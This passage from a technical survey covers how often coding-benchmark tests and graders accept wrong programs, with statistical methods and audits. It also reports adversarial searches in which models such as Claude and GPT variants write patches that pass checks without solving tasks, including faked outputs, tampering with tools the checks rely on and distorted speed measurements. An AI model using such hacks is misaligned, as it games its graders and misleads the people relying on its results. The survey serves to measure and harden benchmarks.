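The choice of cases biases the estimate in both directions. The 280 matching patches are presumably correct, and including them would lower the 6.9% by about half a percentage point. Nobody reviewed the 361 patches that differed only on cases outside the issue, which is a more serious omission. In the PatchDiff sample, half of the wrong patches resolved the issue but broke something else, and this audit could easily miss such faults. Restricting the review to cases within the issue makes each verdict easier to defend but probably makes the total too low.

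The audit also shows that a reference may not match its task description. In SWE-smith, the reference is the original code from before someone inserted the bug, and a language model wrote the issue afterwards. In 15 of the 91 harmless cases, the accepted patch followed the issue more closely than the reference did. A fully automatic comparison would have counted all 15 as errors.

Rajan repeated the procedure on R2E-Gym, another public training set, whose reference patches are real changes from each project's history. Of 485 patches, 81 (16.7%) differed from the reference on a described case, and the first review judged 26 (5.4%) wrong. The second review confirmed 25 of those. Another 59% of the patches differed only outside the issue, compared with 41% in SWE-smith. Rajan attributes the higher share to there being more valid ways to add a feature than to undo a small inserted bug. The reviewers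 treated a difference as harmless if it came from something extra in the developers' change.

In a later sample from Open-SWE-Traces, an Nvidia training set, 9 of 384 accepted patches (2.3%) were wrong. Rajan calls this a minimum because the audit again skipped differences outside the issue. Two of the nine passed because the official tests checked only unrelated work that the developers had included in the same change. On those two tasks, a patch could receive the full reward without addressing the issue at all.

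### TestJack and requirements in the task

PatchDiff starts from the reference and then checks whether a difference matters. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool, TestJack, that instead derives its tests from the task description and uses the reference only to check them.

An AI agent first breaks the description into separate requirements and notes which ones the official tests cover. It reads the accepted patch, looks for requirements the patch may not meet, and writes a test for each suspected fault. TestJack rejects the patch only if a test satisfies three conditions:

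1. The test checks something that the task requires.
2. The reference passes it.
3. The accepted patch fails it.

The second condition removes many tests with wrong expected results. To enforce the first condition, another agent checks each test against the task description and discards any test that demands something the description doesn't. This reviewer must not use the reference patch to work out what the task requires, because it might then treat the developers' arbitrary choices as requirements.

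In one task, an agent had to make a music server record each album's image files and store their locations in its database. The official test checks only that the server finds a file called "cover.jpg" when it scans a folder. The accepted patch finds the file but never creates the database column for its location. TestJack's test looked for that column and found it only with the reference patch. The task description explicitly asks for a new column, so it is hard to dispute that the agent's patch is incorrect.

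Requirements that a description only implies are harder to judge, so Yao and colleagues use the other models in the study as a guide. They count a model as skipping a requirement if most of its accepted patches for the task fail the test. When more than half of the models skip an implied requirement, TestJack attributes the failures to the description and still accepts the patches. If half or fewer skip it, TestJack rejects the patches that fail. It always enforces explicit requirements, however many models miss them.

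One task shows why such a rule is necessary. It called for a flag showing whether a text window is "following the end" of a log. This could mean that the window is at the end, or that it is at the end and also set to scroll automatically. The reference patch uses the second meaning. All 30 accepted patches that TestJack examined used the first, so they failed a test that the reference passed. The rule correctly avoids counting these patches as incorrect.

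The rule is crude, though. If a description has two reasonable readings and 60% of models choose the same one as the reference, the other 40% would count as wrong unless the reviewing agent had already rejected the test. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that most models may also skip a clear requirement, because they share a misreading or because nothing rewards them for meeting it. TestJack would then excuse a real error. The reference check also discards a good test if the developers' own code fails to meet the requirement.

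TestJack rejected 1,545 of 4,487 accepted trials, or 34.4%, where a trial is one agent's attempt at one task.

| Benchmark | Accepted trials | Rejected by TestJack | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 | 7.6% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 219 | 29.2% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 10 | 18.2% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 15 | 53.6% |

DeepSWE, a set of 113 tasks with handwritten tests, accounts for 80% of the rejections. Without it, the overall share would be 18.6%. The SWE-Marathon figure covers only two tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the 7.6% is below even the 9.0% of patches the PatchDiff study identified as wrong. The trials came from a much newer model, so better patches may explain part of the gap.

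Yao and colleagues also tried a cheaper version on DeepSWE, SkillsBench and SWE-Marathon. It examines a few trials per task in detail and then runs the resulting tests on all the others. It rejected 1,863 of the 2,931 accepted trials, or 64%, compared with 43% for the full version. The full version did not reject roughly 950 of those 1,863 trials, but it rejected 349 others that the cheaper version did not. The researchers mainly blame vague task descriptions, since a test that enforces one reading of a vague requirement can reject many patches at once.

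### Two very different results on DeepSWE

Rajan also examined DeepSWE and found far fewer errors. The audit compared the reference patches with 1,344 accepted patches from the five highest-scoring models whose patches were available. Of these accepted patches, 542 (40.3%) behaved differently from the reference on a requirement stated in the task. Two models independently screened the 542, and both flagged 47 as wrong. A stricter review by a model confirmed 12 of the 47 as wrong and classified 20 as harmless and 15 as uncertain. The 12 confirmed errors make up 0.9% of the audited patches, compared with TestJack's 43.5%.

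The two studies used different trials and slightly different versions of the benchmark, and Rajan left out tasks that had already been repaired or excluded. These choices seem unlikely to explain a nearly fiftyfold gap. The share of patches that differ on a stated requirement (40.3%) is close to the share TestJack rejects, which suggests that the studies find similar numbers of differences but apply different standards for which ones are errors. TestJack rejects a patch if it fails one test that the reviewer considers valid, while Rajan requires three model verdicts against the patch and counts every doubtful case as correct.

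Rajan describes the 0.9% as a lower bound, and adding the 15 doubtful cases would raise it only to 2.0%. TestJack's figure could be too high if its reviewer accepts tests for details that the tasks leave open, as it did for the "following the end" flag. Language models made the final decisions in both studies. The most direct way to settle the disagreement would be to have engineers judge a random sample of the same patches without seeing either study's verdict, and to let them answer "unclear".

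## Computing and reporting the rate

The researcher computes the rate by dividing the number of wrong programs the suite accepted by the number of wrong programs run. The rate depends on how the researcher averages over problems, and it can mislead if the sample is small, if some programs are mislabeled, or if the same programs were used to build the tests.

### Averaging over programs or over problems

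The pooled rate is the number of incorrect programs accepted across all problems divided by the total number of incorrect programs, so problems with more incorrect programs count for more. The per-problem mean averages the rates for the individual problems, so every problem counts equally. Machine-learning papers often call these the "micro" and "macro" averages.

Suppose three collections have 100 problems each. In the first, every problem has 100 wrong programs, and its tests accept 4 of them. In the second and third, the tests for 95 problems accept 1% of wrong programs, and the tests for the other five, the weak problems, accept 60%. Few people attempted the weak problems in the second collection, but many did in the third.

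| Collection | Pooled rate | Mean of the per-problem rates | Problems with a rate above 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All problems alike | 4.0% | 4.0% | 0 |
| Five weak problems with 10 wrong programs each | 1.3% | 4.0% | 5 |
| Five weak problems with 1,000 wrong programs each | 21.3% | 4.0% | 5 |

The mean is the same for all three, so you can't tell from it whether the tests are slightly weak everywhere or very weak in a few places. When the weak problems have few programs, they barely affect the pooled rate. Only the last column shows them in both cases, so it helps to report the spread as well as an average. In the Meta study, Chambon and colleagues reported the median and the number of problems above 5% and 20% alongside the mean.

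The pooled rate better predicts how many wrong programs from the same source will pass, while the per-problem mean better describes the suites themselves. They are different quantities, and Xie and colleagues warn against subtracting one from the other. The tests written by Codex caught a slightly smaller share of rejected AtCoder submissions than the official tests did: 0.6 percentage points lower when pooled and 0.4 points lower when averaged over problems. The two measures give similar results there, but the table shows how much they can differ.

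Capping the number of programs per problem also changes the pooled rate. Suppose one problem has 1,000 rejected submissions and another has 50, and a researcher draws at most 100 from each. If the suite accepts 20 of the 100 and none of the 50, the pooled rate in the sample is 20 out of 150, or 13%. But each of the 100 represents ten submissions, so the estimate for the full pool is 200 out of 1,050, or 19%. Researchers who use a cap should either weight the sampled programs this way or state that the rate describes the capped sample.

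### An interval for the rate

A different sample of wrong programs would have given a somewhat different rate. A 95% confidence interval shows how large this effect could be: if researchers drew many samples and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The textbook formula, for a measured rate $\hat f$ on *n* programs, is

$$\hat f \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat f(1-\hat f)}{n}}$$

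This works badly for small samples and for rates near zero, which are common in this field. For 2 wrong programs in 50, the count behind AlphaCode's 4%, it gives −1.4% to 9.4%, though a rate can't be negative. If the suite accepts no wrong programs, the interval runs from 0% to 0%, as if there were no uncertainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small evaluations with known true rates. Even with 100 items, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

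They recommend the Wilson interval, which is nearly as easy to compute:

$$\frac{\hat f+\frac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\frac{\hat f(1-\hat f)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

For 2 in 50, this gives an interval of 1.1% to 13.5%. The more conservative Clopper–Pearson method gives 0.5% to 13.7%. Both methods apply to any proportion, including this false discovery rate.

A suite that accepts none of 100 wrong programs may still have a true rate above zero. If its true rate were 3%, it would reject all 100 with probability 0.97^100, or 4.8%, so the result can't comfortably rule out a rate of about 3%. In general, a suite with a true rate of 3/*n* has about a 5% chance of accepting none of *n* wrong programs. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The Wilson interval gives a slightly higher limit of 3.7% because it allows a 2.5%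 chance of error on this side rather than 5%.

The rule also gives the number of wrong programs a study needs. To support a claim that the rate is below 1%, a suite has to reject about 300 independent wrong programs without accepting any, and for a claim of below 0.1% it has to reject about 3,000.

### Programs that repeat the same mistake

All these intervals assume that the programs are independent. But programs for the same problem face the same tests, so tests with a gap may accept many programs that share one mistake. Counting near-identical programs misses some of this repetition. The 589 wrong submissions that Codex found on AtCoder formed 578 groups by code similarity, but Xie and colleagues sorted them into only 224 bug families.

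Suppose a pool has 100 problems with ten wrong programs each. The tests for four problems accept all ten, and the tests for the other 96 accept none. The rate is 40 out of 1,000, or 4%, with a Wilson interval of 3.0% to 5.4%. But the ten programs for each problem always get the same verdict, so the sample is effectively 100 problems, four of which have weak tests. The Wilson interval for 4 out of 100 is 1.6% to 9.8%.

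Real pools usually fall between these extremes. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the standard error, the quantity that the textbook interval multiplies by 1.96. If $s_i$ is 1 when the suite accepts program *i* and 0 when it rejects it, then

$$SE_{\text{clustered}}^2 = SE^2+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{\text{problems}}\;\sum_{i\neq j}(s_i-\hat f)(s_j-\hat f)$$

The inner sum runs over pairs of programs for the same problem. A pair increases the standard error if its verdicts match and decreases it if they differ. In the example, the formula makes the standard error 3.2 times as large. Miller found a similar factor, 3.05, on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, but only 1.10 on another reading test, so the size of the correction is hard to guess in advance.

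Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight answers by one model to the same prompt. That result comes from mathematics problems, and part of it may reflect how hard each prompt was. If it also held for programs, eight attempts would carry about as much information as 1.7 independent ones.

Resampling by problem, also called the cluster bootstrap, avoids the need for a formula and also works for medians, weighted rates and differences between suites. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) sets out the procedure for repeated measurements of the same item, and it carries over directly:

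1. From the 100 problems, draw 100 at random, putting each one back before the next draw. Some problems will appear twice or more, and others not at all.
2. Keep all the programs for each problem drawn, including the repeats.
3. Compute the rate.
4. Do this at least 1,000 times, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as the interval.

For the example above, this gives an interval of about 1% to 8%. Its upper end is still a little too low because the data include only four weak problems. Bowyer and colleagues found that with small amounts of grouped data, only a Bayesian model that gave each group its own rate produced intervals of the right width. If the tests accept none of the incorrect programs, every resample gives zero and the method fails. The safe choice then is to apply the rule of three to the number of problems instead of the number of programs.

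To compare two suites, researchers should run them on the same programs and use resampling to calculate an interval for the difference in their rates. Xie and colleagues did this with 63 wrong programs that models had written for 41 recent Codeforces problems. With up to 50 inputs per problem, tests by an AI agent accepted 4.8% of the programs and tests made by the *CodeContests+* method accepted 19.1%, a difference of 14.3 percentage points with an interval from 2.8 to 33.1. With 20 inputs, the difference was 12.9 points, but the interval ran from −1.1 to 35.1. Because that interval includes zero, the researchers did not claim that the agent's tests were better at that size.

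### Correcting for wrong labels

A confidence interval accounts only for sampling error. If some programs in the pool are labeled incorrect but are actually correct, a good suite will accept them, and each one will count as a false positive. This inflates the measured rate, and sampling more programs from the same pool will not remove the bias.

Let *e* be the share of the "wrong" pool that is really correct, *t* the suite's true-positive rate and *f* its real false-positive rate. Gupta and Joshi use an equation of the same form to describe a checker that makes both kinds of error. The measured rate *m* mixes the two groups, and rearranging gives the correction:

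$$m=(1-e)\,f+e\,t \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad f=\frac{m-e\,t}{1-e}$$

Suppose a suite accepts 5% of a pool of programs labeled incorrect, 3% of those labels are wrong, and the suite's true-positive rate is 95%. The real false-positive rate is (0.05 − 0.03 × 0.95)/0.97, or 2.2%. More than half of the apparent false positives are correct programs that were mislabeled.

The corrected rate is sensitive to the estimate of *e*. If the 3% came from reading 200 programs and finding 6 correct ones, its Wilson interval is 1.4% to 6.4%. The corrected rate is 3.7% if *e* is 1.4%, but falls below zero, which is impossible, if *e* is 6.4%. The formula also assumes that the suite accepts mislabelled programs as often as other correct ones. This may not hold if the original judge rejected them for something unusual, such as their output format, that the suite also rejects.

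When the rate is low, it is usually better to read the accepted programs. The suite above accepts 50 programs from a pool of 1,000. If a reader finds that 28 of these are correct, the other 22 are real false positives, and the rate is 22 out of roughly 970 wrong programs, or 2.3%. Reading only the 50 accepted programs is nearly enough, because mislabelled programs that the suite rejects barely affect the result. The reader can also be wrong, so a second reader should check some of the verdicts.

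The labels of correct programs need the same attention, since official verdicts also accept some wrong programs, which distorts the true-positive rate. A check of the labels should include its own confidence interval. The AtCoder review overturned none of 202 findings, but Xie and colleagues reported that up to 1.87% could still be mistaken, which is the upper limit of the Wilson interval.

### Keeping the measuring programs apart

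A low false-positive rate on the programs used to write a test suite is weak evidence that the suite will reject other incorrect programs, as the perfect scores in *AetherCode* illustrate. To measure the rate, researchers need programs that were not used to write the tests.

Choosing among finished suites causes a milder version of the same problem. Suppose a team generates 20 suites that all have a true rate of 5%, tries each on its own random sample of 100 wrong programs, and keeps the one that accepts the fewest. The chosen suite will most likely have accepted only one or two, so the team would report 1% or 2%. Testing it on a fresh sample would give an estimate of about 5%. Deleting weak problems or adjusting a filter after looking at the rates causes the same problem.

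To measure a finished suite, researchers can split each problem's wrong programs into two groups, one for building the suite and one for measuring it, with near-copies kept in the same group. To measure a method of writing tests, such as a prompt or an input generator, it is safer to set aside whole problems, because someone who tunes the method on a problem may fit it to that problem's pitfalls.

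It is also worth checking that the separation held. For the AtCoder audit, Xie and colleagues searched the records of 529 agent runs and found no agent that had opened the hidden submissions or official tests.

The pool can depend on the suites under comparison. The Codeforces comparison used 63 wrong programs that at least one of the competing suites had caught. Any wrong program that passed all the suites was left out, so the 4.8% and 19.1% are useful for ranking the suites but too low as false-positive rates. This kind of pool can also favour a suite that finds many bugs the others miss. The researchers checked for this by rebuilding the pool without the agent's findings, and it stayed the same because other suites had also caught every program in it.

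### Estimating the flaws not yet seen

People who measure a suite usually want to repair the gaps they find. After the repair, the old false-positive rate no longer applies, and the rate on the same pool is zero because the tests were changed to reject the incorrect programs that had passed. A fresh pool would give the new rate, but the old pool can also be used to estimate it.

The method comes from the statistician I. J. Good and from Alan Turing, who developed it while breaking the Enigma code. Sort the accepted wrong programs by the flaw in the suite that let each one through, such as "no test with an empty list". If $f_1$ is the number of flaws seen exactly once and *n* the number of wrong programs tried, then

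$$P(\text{the next wrong program passes through a new flaw}) \approx \frac{f_1}{n}$$

This is because, if the programs are shuffled, the last one reveals a new flaw only if no other program passed through the same flaw. The chance that the last program meets this condition is $f_1/n$.

Suppose a suite accepts 30 of 1,000 wrong programs, and a reader traces them to seven flaws, which let through 12, 8, 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1 programs. Three flaws appear only once, so the estimated chance that the next wrong program gets through because of a new flaw is 3/1,000, or 0.3%. The suite's false-positive rate is 3%, but repairing all seven flaws without creating new ones should lower it to about 0.3% on further programs from the same source. Finding another flaw would then take about 330 more wrong programs on average. The 0.3% and 330 are rough because they are based on only three flaws.

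Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, brought this estimate into software testing by comparing testing to ecology, where researchers use the species they have seen only once to judge how many they have missed. His main example uses a fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program huge numbers of semi-random inputs. In 12 hours of testing an image library, it tried 63.6 million inputs and found 447 paths through the code that only one input had taken. The chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, it was below 1 in a million. The calculation is the same here, except that the samples are wrong programs instead of inputs, and the "species" are flaws in a test suite instead of paths.

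Sorting flaws too finely makes more of them appear only once, which raises the estimate, so it is better to group programs by the missing test than by details of their code. One program can also reveal several new flaws at once. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an example in which a single run takes a new branch and raises the number of code elements seen once from 4 to 1,021. After 100 runs, the usual formula gives 10.21, which can't be a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one such element. There are three, so the estimate is 3%.

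The method also assumes that the programs keep coming from the same source. Böhme requires the chance of meeting each species to stay roughly constant, and the estimate covers only what that source can produce. A thousand wrong programs from one model therefore reveal little about flaws in the test suite that only another model's mistakes would expose. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) studied fuzzers that learn from earlier inputs and found that the usual estimates put the risk far too low. An engineer who relied on them might stop testing orders of magnitude too early. The same danger applies when a model is in training, because the programs it writes change.

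Finally, the estimate covers only errors that someone can recognise. Böhme (2018) makes this point about fuzzers in *Assurance in Software Testing*, since they can't count security holes they can't detect. With test suites, the estimate misses any wrong program that the label source marks as correct.

### What to report

Gupta and Joshi found that studies rarely describe their checkers in enough detail for others to reproduce the errors. They recommend reporting both error rates with an interval, results for individual problems and a check of the labels. For a test suite, a reader needs the following:

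- The source and date of the programs, including the model, prompt and temperature if a model wrote them, and whether anyone used them to write or select the tests.
- The source of the labels, how many someone checked, and how many of those were wrong.
- The false-positive rate and the true-positive rate, with the counts behind them.
- A 95% interval for each rate, the method used, and the number of problems as well as programs.
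- The distribution over problems: the pooled rate, the mean, the median, and how many problems exceed a stated limit such as 20%.
- Whether slow programs count as wrong, and the false-positive rate both with and without them.

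## Searching for wrong programs that the tests accept

Researchers can test whether a given attacker, usually a language model, can write even one wrong program that a task's tests accept, rather than measure how many wrong programs in a sample the tests accept. They then report the share of tasks that are hackable, meaning those where the attacker succeeds.

This share can't be converted into a false-positive rate, because a benchmark can have a very low false-positive rate even though most of its tasks are hackable. Suppose a task's tests accept 1 in 1,000 of the wrong programs that a model writes. The tests have a 98% chance of rejecting every program in a sample of 20, which would make the task look sound, but a 99% chance of accepting at least one in a sample of 5,000. An attacker who can guess what the tests leave out may need only one try.

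### The procedure

1. Choose tasks whose reference solution passes its own tests. Decide what the attacker may see and how many attempts it gets.
2. Ask the attacker for programs that pass the tests without solving the task.
3. Run the tests and keep the programs that pass.
4. Confirm by differential testing against the reference that each of these is really wrong.
5. Repeat until the attacker succeeds or the budget runs out. The attacker may see the results of its failed attempts.
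6. Report the share of hackable tasks, together with the attacker, what it could see and the number of attempts.

The fourth step is necessary because attackers that are asked for a wrong program often write a correct one.

### Two attackers on the same 49 tasks

Rajan attacked 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The attacker saw the issue, the tests that a fix has to make pass, and the first 30 lines of the reference patch, and was told not to copy that fix. It could propose three patches per task, and Rajan ran those in which it expressed high confidence.

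With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 25 of 127 patches passed the tests, across 14 tasks. On three of these tasks, the only passing patches were the reference fix, apart from trivial differences. For the others, Rajan ran each patch alongside the reference, as in the audit of training data, and counted it as an exploit if any result differed. This left 11 hackable tasks, or 22.4%. The first version of the study lacked this check and reported 28.6%.

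The table also shows results for a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, averaged over three runs. The last column counts a task only if the difference appears on a case that the issue describes.

| Attacker | Tasks with a passing patch | Hackable tasks | Hackable on a described case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 28.6% | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65.3% | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5, reference withheld | 49.0% | 32.0% | 10.2% |

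The tasks and tests were the same in every row, so the rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests. It also depends on effort, since the three main runs with Sonnet 5.5 found 28, 29 and 28 hackable tasks individually but 35 together. The published counts imply that 21 tasks turned up in all three runs, 8 in two and 6 in only one. Each run therefore found an average of two tasks that the others missed, and a fourth run would probably add about two more.

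The figure of 57.8% is an imprecise estimate for the benchmark, even though the runs agree closely. A result of 28 out of 49 has a Wilson interval of 43% to 70%, and that interval assumes a random sample of tasks. Rajan instead took the first 50 tasks in the benchmark's order, which come from only two of its 12 projects, and dropped one whose reference patch failed.

Some of the exploits may also be valid alternative fixes. A person read Sonnet 4's passing patches and found clear hacks on 8 of the 49 tasks (16.3%), but nobody read the 179 patches by Sonnet 5.5 that differed from the reference. So the 57.8% is best treated as an upper figure for what those three runs found, and the 21.8% as a stricter one.

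Without the excerpt from the reference patch, Sonnet 5.5 got patches past the tests on fewer tasks, and 28 of its 91 passing patches (31%) were the correct fix. With the excerpt, only 6 of 141 passing patches were the correct fix. A short fix may be the easiest way to pass the tests, and Sonnet 5.5 may also have memorized some fixes because the benchmark is public. The 32.0% measured without the excerpt better reflects the conditions of training, where a model doesn't see the reference patch either.

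### Scores on hackable tasks

If weak tests inflate scores, models should do better on hackable tasks. Rajan tested this using the results of 134 public submissions to SWE-bench. On the 28 tasks that Sonnet 5.5 hacked in its first run, the average pass rate was 63.5%, compared with 25.7% on the other 21. Among tasks that people had rated as equally difficult, the gap was 28.6 percentage points. Rajan then drew 2,000 random sets of tasks with the same mix of difficulty, and at most one had a gap that large.

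However, some tests may be easier to pass, whether the patch is right or wrong. All 28 hackable tasks were among the 32 on which the attacker had passed the tests with at least one patch, correct or incorrect. The gap for those 32 tasks was almost the same, at 27.1 points. When the random sets also had to contain the same number of those 32 tasks as the hackable set, about 9% of the random sets matched or exceeded the hackable tasks' gap.

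Combining the three runs gave a clearer result. The 29 tasks that Sonnet 5.5 hacked at least twice had a larger gap than 98.6% of the random sets matched in this way. But the attacker passed the tests on 39 tasks and hacked 35 of them, leaving only four passable tasks that it never hacked. The evidence that weak tests themselves raise the scores is therefore modest.

A higher score on suspect tasks also can't confirm that a search has worked. The score gap was 14.1 points for the 14 tasks from Sonnet 4's unchecked results, and 123 of the 134 submissions did better on those tasks. After Rajan removed the three tasks with only correct fixes, the gap fell to 7.6 points, and random sets of tasks often had a gap that large.

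### Searches on newer benchmarks

Rajan also used Sonnet 5.5 to attack four benchmarks released in 2026. The model usually had one attempt per task without seeing the tests and one after reading them. The standard of proof was stricter here, because a solution counted as a hack only if it failed an additional test or corrected grader that the reference solution passed.

| Benchmark | Tasks attacked | Hackable |
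|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro V2 | 100 | 23 (23%) |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 112 | 9 (8.0%) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 62 | 2 (3.2%) |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 67 | 1 (1.5%) |

The SWE-bench Pro V2 result is striking because the benchmark had just been through a major repair. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) describe repairing or removing 480 of the 731 original tasks, with 23 engineers spending 404 hours on the review. But about 400 of those 480 tasks had faults that could make correct solutions fail. The engineers discarded 33 tasks with insufficient tests and repaired one by adding a single check, but they generally did not write new tests to fill gaps.

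The attack showed that at least 23 of the 100 sampled tasks were still hackable. On another 35, Sonnet 5.5 found a passing patch whose correctness Rajan could not determine. If all those patches were wrong, the hackable share would be 58%.

The DeepSWE result is hard to reconcile with the work of Yao and colleagues, who rejected 1,240 trials that the benchmark's tests had accepted. If only nine tasks accepted wrong patches, each would have to account for an average of 138 of those trials. Either many of the rejections were too strict, or the deliberate attack, which made a couple of attempts per task, missed most of the gaps in the tests. The trials came from several models making many attempts, so they may have covered more possible mistakes than the attack did.

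Tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science require scientific results, such as fitted parameters or reconstructed maps. Rajan gave a more persistent attacker an hour per task and told it to try at least three kinds of attack without reading the tests. It finished its attempts on 61 tasks and passed none of them.

Rajan also tested the graders by altering the correct outputs for 40 tasks in ways known to make them wrong, such as adding noise, rescaling numbers or removing values. The graders for five tasks accepted some of these outputs. The quick attacks had failed on all five tasks, and the persistent attacker had failed on the four it finished. The attackers were looking for ways to avoid doing the work, while the altered outputs tested whether the graders would reject inaccurate results.

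### An audit of terminal tasks

In a terminal task, an agent uses a command line to do a job such as setting up a server, and a set of checks examines the result. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, searched 1,968 such tasks from five benchmarks for hacks, which pass the checks without doing the job. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 attempted the hacks without seeing the checks, and succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16%.

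*Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes the search behind these results. After the attackers had made more than 40,000 attempts, the researchers selected 395 promising tasks, ran more attempts on them and confirmed 331 as hackable, slightly more than the 323 in the other paper.

A language model read each passing attempt to decide whether it was a hack. This step mattered most for Claude Opus 4.6, because 48% of its passing attempts in the second stage were legitimate solutions, compared with 13% for GPT-5.4 and under 3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Zhong and colleagues checked the first 49 tasks with a reported hack by hand and found no mistakes. If those 49 were typical, this is consistent with an error rate of up to about 6% of tasks, by the rule of three.

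Of the 3,632 hacks, Bercovich and colleagues classified 2,243 as having no real logic and 1,071 as faking the expected output. In 428, software on the machine was replaced or altered, sometimes including tools that the checks relied on. These categories overlap. Tampering with the machine's software is best counted separately because adding test cases won't prevent it. Running the checks on a clean machine prevents much of it.

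The total number of hackable tasks is uncertain. The 1,968 tasks include 108 duplicates, leaving 1,860 distinct tasks. A follow-up paper, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), reports that 409 of these, or 22%, are hackable. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, the count rose from 13 to 47 of 89 tasks. Both papers list the same three attackers and 3,632 hacks, so a stronger attacker can't explain the increase. Anyone citing the audit should give both totals.

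### What the attacker knows

Zeng and colleagues also measured how much seeing the checks helps an attacker. They used 102 Terminal-Bench tasks that a weaker model could both solve and hack, so the results don't show how common hackable tasks are. Each attacker had three attempts per task under each condition.

| Attacker | Successful attempts, checks hidden | Tasks hacked, checks hidden | Successful attempts, checks shown | Tasks hacked, checks shown |
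|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 37.3% | 83.3% | 95.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 43.5% | 68.6% | 82.4% | 98.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.9% | 87.3% | 99.3% | 100% |

On the same tasks with the same checks, the share of hacked tasks ranges from 37% to 100%. The choice of model makes a large difference when the checks are hidden but very little when they are shown. The share of hacked tasks is never lower than the share of successful attempts, because a task counts as hacked if any of its three attempts succeeds. A study that reports "an attack success rate" should specify which of these it means.

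### Repairing the tests and searching again

After finding a hack, researchers can add a test that rejects it and search again. The new test must pass with the reference solution and fail with the hack, but Rajan found that tests written by a language model often don't do both. Of 105 such tests that gave a clear result on the reference solution, 65 (61.9%) failed on it. In a run that didn't check the new tests this way, a model acting as judge rated seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one repair.

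Zeng and colleagues automated the whole cycle of attack and repair. A weaker model that could see all the checks attacked each task and then repaired the checks, repeating this for up to 15 rounds. They accepted a repair only if known correct solutions still passed and a fresh attempt could still solve the task. They also moved the checks to a separate machine so that agents could not tamper with them directly.

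After the repairs, Claude Opus 5 hacked 17.6% of the 102 tasks when it couldn't see the checks, down from 87.3%. When it could see them, it hacked 71.6%. When it tried to solve the tasks honestly, its success rate fell only slightly, from 93.1% to 91.2% of attempts. Without the safeguards on repairs, that rate fell to 71.2% because the stricter checks rejected many correct solutions.

### A controlled search with known faults

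In a small experiment, Ray wrote a deliberately faulty checker for simple Python tasks, such as reversing a string or counting vowels, along with a stricter version. A program then generated wrong solutions from templates. Some worked only on the tested inputs, and others printed the expected text instead of returning it.

The faulty checker accepted 53.3% of the wrong programs in the initial round. The search kept the accepted programs, made variations of them and tried again. After this single round of feedback, the checker accepted 100%. The checker was the same in both rounds, so the increase came entirely from the change in the mix of programs. This is the main reason a success rate from an adaptive search can't serve as a false-positive rate for ordinary mistakes.

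The experiment also shows how a search can identify what to fix. In a related test on 100 wrong programs, the faulty checker accepted 55%. Once it stopped accepting printed text, the rate fell to 26%, and adding hidden tests brought it to zero.

These numbers don't carry over to real test suites, because Ray inserted the faults and wrote templates to target them, and the checker accepted far more wrong programs than most of the contest suites in earlier sections did. Variations of an accepted program are likely to be accepted because of the same gap, so the 100% doesn't measure how many different gaps there are.

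A search can be fast because the checker accepts most wrong replies. On another set of tasks, which ask for commands in JSON, Ray found an accepted wrong reply within two tries in 98 of 100 trials. But the checker for those tasks accepted about 87% of the wrong replies, so two wrong replies picked at random would include an accepted one about 98% of the time. A search is much less likely to be this fast when the tests have only one narrow gap.

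### What a failed search leaves open

If an attacker finds nothing, the tests may be sound or the attacker may be too weak. Zhong and colleagues give an example from KernelBench, a benchmark on writing faster code for graphics processors. Attackers without access to the checks made 49 attempts on one task and never found a particular way to distort the speed measurement. Attackers that could read the checks found it twice.

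An automated search can also stop too early. Zeng and colleagues label a repaired task "robust" if the attacker then fails three times in a row and a few other conditions are met. On one KernelBench task with this label, Claude Opus 5 later found another way to make its code appear faster than it was. The label therefore means only that a particular attacker failed within a particular budget.

Running the same attacker more times reduces the effect of luck, but it may not reveal hacks that this attacker would never produce. Using several models, showing them the checks, and trying altered versions of correct outputs can uncover different kinds of gaps. Even then, no finite search can prove that a test suite has no gaps.

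A successful search is also limited evidence of what a model will do in training. An attacker told to cheat may find wrong programs that a model trying to solve the task would rarely write. But a model in training can make far more attempts, and each reward makes it more likely to repeat a successful one. The share of tasks where training will reach a wrong program could therefore be higher or lower than the share of hackable tasks.

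Training can also change how readily a model cheats. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had extra training with reinforcement learning, exploited weaknesses in tasks substantially more often than the related model DeepSeek-V3 did on the same tasks. A search that uses only the model from before training could therefore miss hacks that the trained model would find.

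## Why a fixed pool can miss what training finds

A false-positive rate measured on a pool is an average over the wrong programs in that pool. Training rewards whatever passes, so it shifts the model's wrong programs towards ones the tests accept. The false-positive rate on the model's own output can therefore climb from 1% to almost 100% without any change to the tests.

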